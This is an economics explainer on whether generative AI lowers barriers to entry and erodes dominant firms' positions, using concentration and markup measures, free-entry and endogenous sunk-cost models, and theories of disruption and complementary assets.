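# Whether AI diffusion lowers entry barriers enough to erode incumbent dominance

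## What it means for AI to erode the position of established firms

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or actions on request. Firms now use it for work they used to pay skilled people to do, such as programming, drafting, design and customer support. Economists disagree about how this affects competition. If skilled work becomes cheap, a small new firm may be able to offer what only a large one could before. But the large firm can buy the same tools, and it already has the customers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares their economic policies, wrote a note on this for competition authorities. *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) examines whether AI lowers barriers to entry or reinforces the position of incumbents, which control data, computing power and families of connected products. An incumbent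 is a firm already established in a market, usually with a large share of sales. An entrant is a firm newly selling there, and it need not be a start-up. A supermarket chain that opens a bank, for example, is an entrant in banking.

### Entry barriers

An entry barrier is a cost or disadvantage that a newcomer must bear and an established firm does not, or no longer does. Someone who opens a café needs an espresso machine, a lease and a hygiene permit, while the café across the road paid for all of these years ago and already has regular customers.

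Economists have never agreed on what counts as a barrier to entry. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the disagreement to two definitions. Joe Bain, in 1956, counted any advantage that lets established sellers keep prices above the competitive level for a long time without attracting newcomers. His definition included large capital requirements and economies of scale (unit costs that fall as output grows). George Stigler, in 1968, counted only costs that newcomers pay and incumbents do not. Under Stigler's definition, an espresso machine is not a barrier to opening a café, however much it costs, because every café has to buy one.

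Stigler's version is cleaner but gives odd results. Carlton (2005), in *Barriers to Entry*, repeats one example in which a government lets only 100 firms into an industry and sells the 100 licences on an open market. Old and new firms pay the same price for a licence, so there is no barrier by Stigler's test, although nobody can become the 101st firm. Carlton prefers to ask how quickly entry brings down high prices. For example, if an incumbent ties its distributors to exclusive five-year contracts and a fifth of them expire each year, its protection fades on a known schedule. This question suits AI well because incumbents are adopting the same tools while newcomers set up, and a three-year delay may be all the incumbents need.

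McAfee and Mialon add a distinction that matters for the whole subject. Some barriers deter entry by themselves, and others only reinforce those. They put switching costs, the trouble and expense a customer faces in changing supplier, among the barriers that work alone. Economies of scale, they argue, keep newcomers out only where customers are slow to switch. Now consider which costs generative AI cuts. The OECD's note cites work in which programmers with an AI assistant finished coding tasks up to 55 percent faster, and it describes software start-ups that release a first product with a handful of engineers. So the cost of making the product falls. A hospital's reluctance to move its patient records to a firm it has never heard of is another matter, and cheaper code does little about it. (AI may help newcomers here as well. The OECD expects AI search and chat tools to make it easier for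 buyers to find and compare sellers.)

### Four outcomes in one invented market

People who write that AI will "disrupt" incumbents may mean that more firms will start, different firms will lead, concentration will fall, or markups will fall. Concentration is the share of a market's sales that goes to its largest firms. A markup is the price divided by the cost of producing one more unit, and economists use it as a measure of market power.

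Imagine a market for invoicing software in which four firms hold 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of sales. Each charges $30 a month for a subscription that costs $20 a month to serve, so the markup is 30/20, or 1.5. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms:

0.30² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.26

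The index runs from near 0, for a market of many small firms, to 1, for a monopoly. Four firms of equal size would give 0.25, so this market is a little more concentrated than that. American officials square percentages instead of fractions, which makes the maximum 10,000. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page works through these same four shares and arrives at 2,600. It treats anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated and 1,000 to 1,800 as moderately so. (According to one story that ProMarket (2024) passes on, the department moved to whole numbers because squaring fractions vexed its staff.)

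Then AI makes invoicing software cheap to write, and 200 new firms open. Most find a few dozen customers. Together they win 2 percent of sales, or an average of 0.01 percent each. The four old firms use AI to answer support questions, which cuts their cost of serving a customer from $20 to $18. They lower the price to $28. The two largest, which can offer new features to the most customers, take some business from the two smaller ones.

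| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 4 | 204 |
| Shares of the four old firms | 30, 30, 20, 20 percent | 33, 31, 17, 17 percent |
| HHI | 0.260 | 0.263 |
| Price per month | $30 | $28 |
| Markup | 1.50 | 1.56 |

With 200 newcomers, the market has 51 times as many firms as before, but the leaders are the same, and concentration and the markup are both slightly higher. The newcomers add only about two millionths to the concentration index because it squares each firm's market share. Customers nevertheless pay less. An incumbent can therefore tighten its hold on a market while its customers get a better deal, so whether this outcome is a problem depends on whether the concern is incumbent dominance or the prices customers pay.

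The other outcomes don't always occur together either. If a single newcomer had taken all the customers of one of the 30 percent firms, the market would have a new leader, but its HHI would still be 0.26. Concentration can also fall while markups rise, as Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) show with a model in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* As AI gets cheaper in their model, smaller firms adopt it and take sales from large ones, but the adopters' costs drop, so the average markup keeps rising.

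A market like the invented one may already exist. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) reports a growing gap between the number of new ventures and their quality since generative AI appeared. The paper's explanation is that the hard part is now developing, coordinating and refining a venture rather than starting one.

### Why the measurements disagree

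Marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, rarely appears in a firm's accounts, so economists have to infer it. One way is to use the theory that a profit-maximising firm sets its price at ε/(ε−1) times marginal cost, where ε is the percentage of sales it loses when it raises its price by 1 percent. A firm that would lose 3 percent charges a markup of 3/2, and one that would lose 5 percent charges 5/4. When customers have fewer alternatives, ε is smaller and the markup is higher.

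Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, review the best-known estimate of the average American markup, which rises from about 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2018. They doubt it because it depends on assumptions about accounting data and because it assigns each firm a single markup, so Sony gets one number for games, films, electronics and a Japanese life insurer. They add that even a correct estimate would not show whether prices had risen or costs had fallen. New information technology often raises fixed costs (costs that do not grow with the amount sold) and lowers marginal ones. Markups then rise without anticompetitive conduct, and AI could easily have the same effect.

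Concentration is hard to measure, even though sales are on record, because it requires deciding which firms compete with each other. Shapiro and Yurukoglu use hardware stores as their example. Suppose 100 equal cities each have one local store, and then two national chains, Home Depot and Lowe's, replace them all and split the sales in every city equally. The national HHI rises from 0.01 to 0.5, while the HHI in each city falls from 1 to 0.5. Shoppers have gained a choice, but an economist with only national figures would report a collapse of competition.

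*Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, 2018) found that national concentration in the United States rose between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell. When a top firm opened a site, local concentration declined and stayed lower for at least seven years. The local measure matters because, in an example Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues later gave, a coffee shop in Manhattan does not compete with one in Seattle. However, Shapiro and Yurukoglu point out that the data company had imputed most of the local sales figures. By contrast, *The Evolution of U.S. Retail Concentration* (Smith and Ocampo, 2021) found that retail concentration rose locally as well as nationally. *Local and National Concentration Trends in Jobs and Sales* (Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen, 2023) found that local employment concentration fell by 5 percent between 1992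 and 2017 because jobs shifted between industries. Had the mix of industries stayed as it was in 1992, local concentration would have risen by about 9 percent.

Defining markets by product raises the same difficulty as defining them by place. The US Census groups goods by how firms make them, so soda cans are in the same industry as paint cans but not plastic soda bottles. One Census code covers at least 42 kinds of product, including mouthwash and hair dye. In *Concentration in Product Markets*, Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang (2023) instead used a survey that asks about 25,000 American consumers a year which brands they buy, and sorted the answers into 336 markets that a shopper would recognise. The median HHI in these markets fell from 2,362 in 1994 to 2,045 in 2019 on the 10,000-point scale. When the researchers merged the same markets into broad sectors, concentration rose over the same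 period. Shapiro and Yurukoglu interpret this as successful firms moving into neighbouring markets, which makes the firms bigger overall and each market more competitive.

Critics writing in The Sling, a competition policy publication, object that Shapiro and Yurukoglu's way of weighing evidence could never produce a finding of rising concentration. They point to ride-hailing, which has two American companies, and credit cards, which have three dominant networks. The objection seems too strong for the consumer survey, which could have shown rising concentration in narrow markets but showed a fall. However, the survey leaves out most of what businesses sell to each other, as well as local services such as dentists and plumbers.

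Firooz and colleagues use industry codes and the accounts of listed companies to test how AI use relates to concentration. Industry codes can be broad; one Census code, "Software Publishers", covers operating systems, databases and computer games. A three-person firm that takes customers from a listed one appears in such data only through the listed firm's lost sales.

### Who uses AI, who develops it, and which AI

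Claims about AI and competition often conflate firms that use AI with firms that develop it. Most firms only use it. An accountant might draft letters with it, and a factory might use it to predict when a machine will break. A few firms develop AI, including the makers of foundation models, the very large general systems on which other products run. AI could spread sales among thousands of accountants while those accountants all buy their AI from the same few suppliers. Many start-ups fall between the two groups, selling their own products but running them on another company's model.

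The effect on established firms also depends on the kind of AI. Before generative AI, most business AI predicted or classified, for example by estimating which borrowers would default or which customers would leave. Such predictions improve with a firm's own records, and large firms have more of them. Generative models are already trained on vast amounts of general material, so a new firm can use one without any records of its own. Economists often describe generative AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity did.

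The findings in the OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) differ between AI adopters and developers and between generative and non-generative AI, so an average across them would be of little use. Firms that adopted non-generative AI show no significant gain in market power. For generative AI, the data are only descriptive so far, and they suggest openings for smaller firms as well as advantages for firms with stronger existing capabilities. Among developers, AI patenting is associated with faster growth in markups, especially in information and communication technology.

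Three advantages come up again and again as the incumbents' protection, in both groups:

- Data: an established firm holds years of records on its customers and operations, and it can use them to make AI work better than a newcomer's.
- Distribution: it already has sales channels and customers, so it can put a new AI feature in front of millions of people who never went looking for one.
- Compute: firms that own data centres and advanced chips, or can afford to rent them in bulk, can train and run AI on a scale that newcomers cannot match.

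Economists use the term "complementary assets" for whatever a firm needs, besides a technology itself, to profit from that technology. These include licences and trust.

### The main views, and where they part

Those who expect AI to favour newcomers argue that it lowers the cost of skilled work, so firms can compete at a smaller size and markets will split among more and smaller firms. Those who expect it to favour incumbents argue that AI is most profitable for firms that already have data, customers and enough sales to spread the cost of adopting it. Firooz and colleagues think each side is right at a different stage, with large firms gaining while few firms use AI and smaller ones catching up as it spreads. They believe the United States, where about 18 percent of firms use AI, has already reached the second stage. A fourth view, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental,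 Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), is that use will spread widely while supply stays concentrated, because new firms build applications on infrastructure that a few incumbents own. This view is compatible with any of the others, which mostly concern firms that use AI rather than firms that develop it.

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the four outcomes. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), a study of all firms newly registered in China from 2021 to 2024, found that generative AI mainly encouraged small firms to enter, and concluded that AI may reduce concentration. That finding is about how many firms start, but concentration depends on how sales are divided among firms, and the invoicing market shows that the two can differ widely.

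The rest of the disagreement is over facts:

- Did electricity, computers, the internet and cloud computing help small firms catch up, or did large firms absorb each of them and grow?
- Is AI behind the recent rise in new businesses, or would those businesses have started anyway?
- Do the new firms survive, grow and stay independent? The OECD finds that large incumbents frequently buy AI start-ups, which removes the rival and keeps the product.
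- Which firms adopt AI, and do the ones that adopt it gain sales or merely keep up?
- In software, where the cost of making the product has fallen furthest, do data, distribution and customer ties still hold buyers in place?
- Does the supply of advanced AI stay in a few hands? An OECD policy brief of 2026 counts 47 developers of language models in April of that year, up from 9 in January 2024, but a count of developers is not a count of who has the customers, or of who can build a frontier system, one among the most capable in existence at the time.

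## The case that cheap capability splits markets among more firms

Someone starting a company to sell invoicing software in 2020 needed programmers, a designer, a lawyer to draft the customer contract, and people to write the marketing and answer support requests. The firm had only a little work for most of them, but it had to pay them before it had any customers. People who expect AI to favour newcomers argue that if AI can do much of each job for a few dollars, a founder needs less money before the first sale and fewer customers to stay in business, so more people can afford to try. Each new firm would take a little business from the established ones, leaving sales spread over many more sellers.

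### From cheaper tasks to smaller firms

Experiments reviewed in Fruits and Stout's *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) support the claim that these tasks have become cheaper. Professionals who wrote business documents with ChatGPT took about 40 percent less time than those without it, and graders rated their work about 18 percent better. Law students with AI tools worked 50 to 130 percent faster. In three field experiments with nearly 5,000 programmers, an AI assistant raised the number of tasks they completed each week by 26 percent. The tools in these trials date from 2024 or earlier, so a founder can now buy much better ones.

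Who gains most from AI matters for competition. When a large company gave its customer support agents an AI assistant, they resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, but the least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more. The OECD describes an experiment with more than 750 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, in which GPT-4 improved the work of the weaker consultants by 43 percent and that of the strongest by 17 percent. An established firm already employs good lawyers and designers. A founder who drafts her own contract is a beginner at law, so she gains more from the help. But she is also less able than a lawyer to notice a faulty clause. On a task just beyond the AI's abilities, the consultants did worse with it because they trusted plausible wrong answers.

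When AI makes tasks cheaper, a firm can be viable at a smaller size. Economists usually measure this size by minimum efficient scale, the smallest output at which a firm's cost per unit is about as low as it can get. A simpler measure is the number of customers a firm needs to break even. In the invoicing market, a subscription sells for $30 a month and costs $20 a month to serve, which leaves $120 a year per customer to cover fixed costs. A firm with fixed costs of $1 million a year needs 8,334 customers. If AI cuts its fixed costs to $250,000, it needs 2,084.

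Firms can also grow in smaller steps. According to the OECD, small teams with AI can handle customer support, compliance monitoring and demand forecasting that once took large workforces. It puts the cost of an AI agent at $0.25 to $0.50 per customer conversation, against $3 to $6 for a person, though the figure comes from Teneo.ai, which sells such agents. A start-up that sells financial analysis tools can let clients ask questions in plain English by connecting its product to another company's model. In parts of Africa, lenders use AI to judge borrowers by their phone use and payment records, so they can lend where few people have a formal credit history.

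The OECD also lists costs of adopting AI, including data infrastructure, staff training, cybersecurity and connecting AI to older systems. Most of these burden small firms more, although a new firm has no older systems to connect.

The best evidence that founders need less money and experience comes from China. *AI as "Co-founder"* compares neighbourhoods where someone had filed an AI patent in the 2010s with others in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, new firms in the AI neighbourhoods had fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams, and fewer of their founders had started another firm in the previous three years. The increase came in fields such as retail, business services and online platforms. Construction and manufacturing, where much of the cost is in buildings and machines, saw slightly fewer new firms. The researchers interpret the fall in shareholders as less need for outside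 money. But registrations of firms with more than 1 million yuan of capital also fell in the AI neighbourhoods, so some founders may simply have started small instead of large. (American business applications have risen too, by 24 percent since ChatGPT appeared according to PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026), but a rise over time does not identify its cause.)

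### How many firms fit in a market

In a standard economic model, firms enter a market as long as the next one can expect to cover its fixed costs. Suppose customers spend S dollars a year, split equally among N identical firms, and each firm has fixed costs of F dollars a year. Each firm then sells S/N.

How much of that it keeps depends on how the firms compete. The model follows the French economist Cournot, who in 1838 described firms that each choose how much to sell and let the market set the price. A firm that sells one more unit gains the price p, but it also pushes the price down a little on everything else it sells. If total spending is fixed and the firm has 1/N of the market, its net gain is p(1 − 1/N). It expands until that gain equals its marginal cost, c:

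p(1 − 1/N) = c, so (p − c)/p = 1/N

With 10 firms, each keeps 10 cents of every dollar of sales after marginal costs. With 20 firms, each keeps 5 cents. Profit before fixed costs is therefore S/N × 1/N, or S/N². Entry stops when this has fallen to F:

N = √(S/F)

Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, take the formula from the economist John Sutton. In a market where customers spend $100 million a year, it gives these results:

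| | Fixed cost of $1 million | Fixed cost of $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 10 | 20 |
| Sales per firm | $10 million | $5 million |
| Profit before fixed cost | $1 million | $250,000 |
| HHI | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Markup | 1.11 | 1.05 |

With a fixed cost of $1 million, an eleventh firm would reduce each firm's profit before fixed costs to about $826,000, so nobody enters. When AI cuts the fixed cost to $250,000, the number of firms doubles to 20 and the price falls by about 5 percent. Each of the original ten firms loses half its sales to the new firms, even if it has made no mistakes.

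The most important assumption is that customers will buy from a newcomer as readily as from an established firm. Polo (2016), in *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*, defends the related assumption that all firms have access to the same technology, arguing that patents and private know-how lose their force in the long run. He is more guarded about equal treatment by customers, which he calls a convenient assumption. That assumption failed in the invented invoicing market, where 200 newcomers together won 2 percent of sales. The model also takes the fixed cost as given, but firms may bid it back up where they can win customers by outspending each other on quality or advertising.

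Polo compares several kinds of competition and finds that the size of the effect varies a good deal between them. If the market again starts with 10 firms that just break even, and the fixed cost falls to a quarter of its original level, there is room for 15 firms when each competes only with the two whose products most resemble its own. There is room for 37 when customers choose among all the products but have strong personal tastes. The number rises in each case, which gives the argument some support. Fiercer price competition works in the other direction, because thinner margins cover fewer firms' fixed costs. AI tools that help customers compare offers could therefore leave a market with lower prices and fewer firms.

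### Why established firms may respond slowly

The formula compares two end points and leaves out how newcomers win customers from incumbents. To explain this, people who hold this view usually cite research on why large companies mishandle new technology.

The best-known account is Clayton Christensen's theory of disruption. In *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015) object to using the word for any shake-up of an industry and reserve it for a specific process. Incumbents keep improving their products for their most demanding and profitable customers. A newcomer starts with people the incumbents neglect, either those who would accept something simpler at a lower price or those who buy nothing at all. It then improves its product until the incumbents' main customers want it too. Xerox, for example, sold expensive copiers to large corporations while school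 librarians made do with carbon paper. In the late 1970s other companies began selling small copiers to the librarians, and they gradually moved into Xerox's main market.

Xerox's neglect made business sense at the time. Christensen's team interviewed managers of disk drive companies and found that the companies' budgeting favoured projects with high margins and familiar customers, which left little money for projects aimed at small, uncertain markets. A large law firm could be in a similar position today. A shopkeeper who has never paid a lawyer might pay $20 for a contract written by AI, but the firm has little reason to compete for that sale.

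The theory is less encouraging for a start-up that offers a better product to the incumbents' best customers. Christensen and colleagues expect incumbents to fight back or buy the newcomer. In the disk drive industry, only 6 percent of entrants that took this route succeeded. The theory also requires that incumbents' products have become better than many customers need, one of the four elements in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* That may be true of some business software, which has hundreds of unused features, but it is less plausible for medical advice.

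*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) explains Xerox's trouble differently. Xerox had invented the core technology, and small copiers needed little new science, yet the company took almost eight years to bring out a competitive model and lost half its market share in the meantime. Henderson and Clark argue that a company can know everything about a product's parts and still be unable to put them together in a new way. In their example, a maker of large ceiling fans has a motor group and a blade group, and each has learned over the years what it needs to hear from the other. A portable fan has nearly the same parts, but the motor now sits in the room beside the blade, and size, noise and airflow affect each other in new ways. The two groups keep meeting but may be discussing the wrong things, and nobody notices until the product fails because all the parts are familiar.

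Henderson and Clark tested the idea on the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon chips. They collected data on every product development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed over a hundred people. The core technology barely changed, but manufacturers redesigned how the parts worked together four times, and each time a new entrant took the lead.

Their research covers manufactured products, so it applies to AI by analogy. An advertising agency, for example, might have a copywriting department, a design department and account managers who carry work between them. It could give each department an AI tool and keep all the handovers. A newcomer might have one person take a campaign from the client's brief to finished images in an afternoon, with no handovers. If the agency bills by the hour, it also loses revenue for every hour it saves, while the newcomer can charge a fixed price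 from the start.

The analogy is convincing about delay but less convincing about the outcome. Xerox lost half its market share and survived. In chip-printing equipment, the lead passed from one company to another, which is evidence that incumbents can be beaten but not that sales spread across more firms.

### Who holds the view now

The OECD presents the fullest current version of this argument in a 2025 note, though it does not endorse the view outright. It writes that lower costs are "enabling micro-vendors to contest markets traditionally dominated by larger incumbents". It adds that small firms can now produce professional marketing without an agency and tailor products to individual customers, so they can compete on something other than size. The OECD calls its examples illustrative because many come from press reports.

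Fruits and Stout, writing for the International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, are less hesitant. They state that "AI lowers minimum viable scale in many downstream markets" and use this to argue against forcing AI developers to share data or access. Their evidence that entry has become easier comes mainly from the Chinese study and the OECD's note, so the three documents provide less support than three independent sources would.

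Investors and the business press make the argument too. Andrew Chen of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that profits when start-ups do well, expects AI to widen the range of people who can build one, but he thinks easier coding leaves the other demands of running a company in place (EconoTimes, *Andreessen Horowitz sees AI widening the pool of startup founders*). SUCCESS's *Agentic AI Startups Are Rewriting the Rules of Competition* (2026) borrows the phrase "second great compression" from Harvard Business Review and urges business owners to act before AI start-ups "eat their market". In *AI-native companies are testing a leaner model of scale*, Teo (2026) cites research on more than 2,900 start-ups in which companies built around AI had smaller workforces and fewer layers of management, but he notes that this doesn't prove smaller teams are more productive.

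### The objection that incumbents can buy the same tools

An established firm can subscribe to the same AI as a newcomer, and it has other advantages too. Cohen (2024), in *AI startups require new strategies*, lists mature products, sales channels, brand, trust and cash. He thinks start-ups had advantages of their own when mobile phones and the internet arrived, but that many of those are missing this time. Christensen would agree that incumbents have the advantage when an AI product serves their existing customers better. *Foundations for Growth*, which he co-wrote for MIT Sloan Management Review, says incumbents are not always first with such improvements but "almost always end up on top".

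Supporters of the newcomers can reply that newcomers need only the same access to AI as the old firms. In the free-entry model, everyone's fixed costs fall by the same amount, and the old firms still lose half their sales. Before the fall, they were protected because an eleventh firm could not earn back the $1 million fixed cost. Supporters can add that a firm may own a tool without reorganising around it, as Xerox did with a technology it had invented.

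The reply works if AI mainly cuts the cost of setting up, but not if it also makes each sale cheaper for established firms than for new ones, perhaps because they have years of customer records to use with it. Polo shows that the firms with the cost advantage then grow, small firms leave, and total output stays the same, provided some small firms remain that only just break even.

Suppose that, in the market with 20 firms and fixed costs of $250,000, four firms can now serve customers for 16 percent less than the rest. Each of the four grows from 5 to 20 percent of sales. Only four of the other sixteen survive, with 5 percent each. The HHI is 0.17, higher than the 0.10 from before AI lowered any costs. The price is the same as it was with 20 firms, because it still has to just cover the smallest firms' costs, so customers could not tell from their bills that the market had become more concentrated.

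## The case that AI strengthens established firms

People who expect AI to favour established firms think it will create cost advantages like the one that let four firms take most of the invented market. They accept that AI makes skilled work cheaper for everyone, but think a large firm can get more out of each tool. If everyone's costs fall, the leaders may also spend the savings on a better product that small firms can't match.

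### Fixed costs and the size of the firm

A chatbot subscription costs a small firm about as much per person as it costs a large one, but many uses of AI need more than a subscription. An insurer that wants AI to assess photos of damaged cars may have to collect examples, train a general model further on them, connect it to the claims system, and teach staff when to overrule it. Most of these costs stay the same whether the insurer handles a thousand claims a year or a million. Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI* therefore relates the cost of an AI system to how capable it has to be and how widely the firm can use it.

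In the model of automation in *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026), a firm compares the cost of workers with the cost of AI for each task. Workers cost about the same per unit of work, however much work there is. AI costs a fixed amount to prepare for the task, plus a small amount each time it runs.

Suppose checking a parcel for damage costs 5 cents when a person does it and 1 cent when an AI system does it, but the system also costs $100,000 a year to set up and maintain. A firm that uses the system saves 4 cents on each parcel, so it needs to check 2.5 million parcels a year to break even.

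| | 1 million parcels | 50 million parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Cost with workers | $50,000 | $2.5 million |
| Cost with AI | $110,000 | $600,000 |
| Lowest cost per parcel | 5 cents | 1.2 cents |

The small firm can buy the same technology, but it would lose money on it. If the fixed cost falls to $20,000, the break-even point falls to 500,000 parcels and the small firm automates too. Automation therefore starts in large firms and reaches smaller ones as computing gets cheaper.

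To estimate how quickly firms will automate visual work, Lashkari and colleagues fine-tuned image-recognition models and measured how much computing each level of performance required. They applied the results to visual tasks across the American economy, 1,920 of them according to a talk notice on OxTalks, Oxford University's events site. They then fitted their economic model to the number of firms that used computer vision in 2023 and assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper. They project that by 2035, 23 percent of firms will have automated some visual work and will employ 60 percent of workers, making them on average about five times as large, by number of workers, as the other firms.

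Scale accounts for about 63 percent of the variation between tasks in how well AI competes with workers. A March 2026 draft put the share at about three-quarters. So in this model, how much of a task a firm has to do matters more than how cheaply AI does each unit.

However, firms can share an AI system instead of each building their own. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) compare these options in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, which shares two authors with *AI and Scale*. They identified 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations and surveyed 3,778 people who knew the work about how accurate it had to be. If every firm builds its own system, automation is worthwhile for only 10.8 percent of the pay that goes to these tasks, and more than 99.99 percent of firms automate nothing. If one supplier builds a system for each narrow industry, such as dentists' offices, the share of pay rises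 to 96.7 percent. With one supplier for the whole economy it is 99.6 percent, though Li and colleagues treat that as an upper limit. *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024) had already suggested that selling AI as a service would speed up adoption for the same reason.

General models that firms can buy seriously weaken the argument from fixed costs. Many of today's models can read photographs and documents without fine-tuning, so a small firm that buys AI is much closer to sharing a system with other firms than to building its own. The scale advantage then belongs to the supplier instead of its largest customers. Each firm still has to connect the AI to its own systems and change how people work, but these costs may grow with the size of the firm. A company with 5,000 employees and software from the 1990s has more to reorganise than a company with five. Large firms may still gain more in practice. Firooz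 and colleagues find that firms advertising for more AI specialists grew faster, but this could have causes other than fixed costs.

### Sales, data and better products

Many people who expect incumbents to win describe a loop in which sales produce data, data improve the product, and the better product wins more sales. Firooz and colleagues build the first step into their model by treating data as a by-product of production, so a firm that sells ten times as much has ten times as much data. In their basic model, though, firms sell their data to AI developers in an open market, and small firms can then buy AI that large firms' data helped to improve. The loop only works if a firm benefits from its own data in a way that others can't, a case Firooz and colleagues examine separately.

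Even then, the loop may be weak. Suppose that 1 percent more data makes a product e percent better than a rival's, and that a product 1 percent better brings in s percent more sales. A firm that starts with 1 percent more sales than its rival then gains another e × s percent in the next round. If e × s is greater than 1, the lead keeps growing until the rival has almost nothing. If it is 0.5, the lead levels off. A firm with a 10 percent lead from its brand gains another 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and ends up about 20 percent ahead.

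Li and colleagues measured something close to e, the percentage by which a product improves when a firm has 1 percent more data. They estimated how the share of human work that an image-recognition system can replace changes with the number of training examples. A 1 percent increase in examples raised this share by 0.006 to 0.023 percent, depending on the task and the size of the system. For a simple task with 100,000 examples, the increase was 0.009 percent. At that rate, ten times as much data would let the system replace only about 2 percent more work. Training for longer helped more than adding data in every case they report. If e is about 0.01, the loop between sales, data and quality runs away only when a product that is 1 percent better can double a firm's sales.

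These results come from fine-tuning image classifiers, and data could matter more elsewhere. For example, a bank that handles millions of payments will see a new kind of fraud before a small bank does. Firooz and colleagues also describe research by Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, who found that cheaper computing favoured large firms with plenty of data, while better methods for processing raw data, including those behind today's language models, favoured small ones.

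Some data protect an incumbent without creating a feedback loop. A hospital's patient records make it harder for the hospital to switch software suppliers, even though they don't improve the software for other hospitals. More training data would not help a newcomer overcome that difficulty.

### Who profits when copying is easy

In the early 1970s EMI, a British company better known for its records, introduced the CT scanner. Within about six years of entering the American market it had lost the lead, and by the eighth year it had left the business. Hospitals needed training and repairs for such a complicated machine, and General Electric already had the staff to provide them.

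EMI is one of the cases in *Profiting from technological innovation* (Teece, 1986), which tries to explain why innovators often earn little from their inventions while imitators, customers and other companies benefit. If a product is hard to copy, the inventor has time to build a sales force or hire someone else's. If it is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, such as General Electric's repair staff.

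In a later chapter, *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, Teece adds that until an industry settles on a standard design, a newcomer can win with a better idea of what the product should be. Afterwards competitors sell much the same thing, so low costs and good distribution matter more. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel review the evidence in *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation* and conclude that protection against copying and ownership of specialised assets have to be considered together.

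Teece's argument weakens the case that AI helps newcomers, because AI makes products cheaper to copy as well as to invent. For example, a start-up with 2,000 invoicing customers might use AI tools to build a feature that predicts which bills will be paid late, with two people working for three months. An established firm with 300,000 subscribers then builds its own version in about the same time and turns it on for everyone. If the feature is worth $2 a month to each subscriber, the established firm can earn $7.2 million a year from it, while the start-up earns $48,000. Had the copy taken two years, the start-up might have had time to win many more customers.

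Incumbents are not always so quick, as Xerox's slow answer to the small copier showed.

AI may also supply some of the missing assets. Teece distinguishes generic assets, which anyone can buy or rent, from specialised ones that a firm has to build for its product. A new software firm once needed a support team, translators and people to write its sales material. If it can now rent an AI system that does most of this work, these assets have become generic and no longer protect the incumbent. AI is less useful for getting a banking licence, a place on a hospital's list of approved suppliers, or engineers who can repair a scanner the same day. Teece's argument is therefore stronger in medicine and banking than in industries such as online retail, where an incumbent's advantage may come largely from skilled office work.

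### Why cheaper inputs may buy better products instead of more rivals

In many markets firms choose their own fixed costs by deciding how much to spend on research, design or advertising. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) calls this spending an endogenous sunk cost. It is "sunk" because a firm can't get the money back by leaving the market, and "endogenous" because firms choose the amount.

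Suppose again that customers spend S dollars a year in total. Each buys whichever product offers the most quality per dollar, so a product that is twice as good sells for twice the price. Each unit costs the same to produce, whatever its quality. As in Cournot's model, each firm's margin (the part of the price left after marginal cost) equals its share of sales. If one firm has quality u and the other N − 1 firms have quality v, its share s is:

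s = 1 − (N − 1)/(1 + (N − 1)u/v)

When all the firms have the same quality, this gives 1/N. The firm's sales are S × s and its margin is s, so it earns S × s² before paying for quality.

Now let quality cost F = F₀u^β. The number F₀ is the general level of costs, and β is how steeply costs rise with quality. If β is 4, a product that is 10 percent better costs 46 percent more to develop. Firms raise quality until a further improvement costs as much as it earns. A small improvement, starting from equal quality, earns 2S(N − 1)²/N³ times the percentage increase in quality, and it costs βF times the same percentage. So:

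2S(N − 1)²/N³ = βF

Firms enter until the profit of S/N² only just covers F. Putting S/N² in place of F gives:

2(N − 1)²/N = β, which is the same as N + 1/N − 2 = β/2

Both S and F₀ have disappeared. The number of firms depends only on β, and when β is 4 it is about 3.7. Since there is no such thing as 0.7 of a firm, that means three. In a market where customers spend $100 million a year, the amounts for each firm are:

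| | Three firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before spending on quality | $11.1 million | $6.3 million |
| Spending on quality | $7.4 million | $7.0 million |
| Left over | $3.7 million | −$0.8 million |

A fourth firm can't avoid the problem by spending less on development. With three firms, the price is 1.5 times marginal cost. A product two-thirds as good would have to sell for two-thirds of that price, which equals marginal cost and would leave nothing to pay for development.

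Suppose AI cuts F₀ to a quarter of its previous level. In the free-entry model, the same cut doubled the number of firms from 10 to 20. In this model, each of the three firms still spends $7.4 million, because the amount worth spending depends on how much customers spend, not on how cheap programmers are. The same spending now produces a product that is 41 percent better. A firm that kept the savings would lose customers to the other two.

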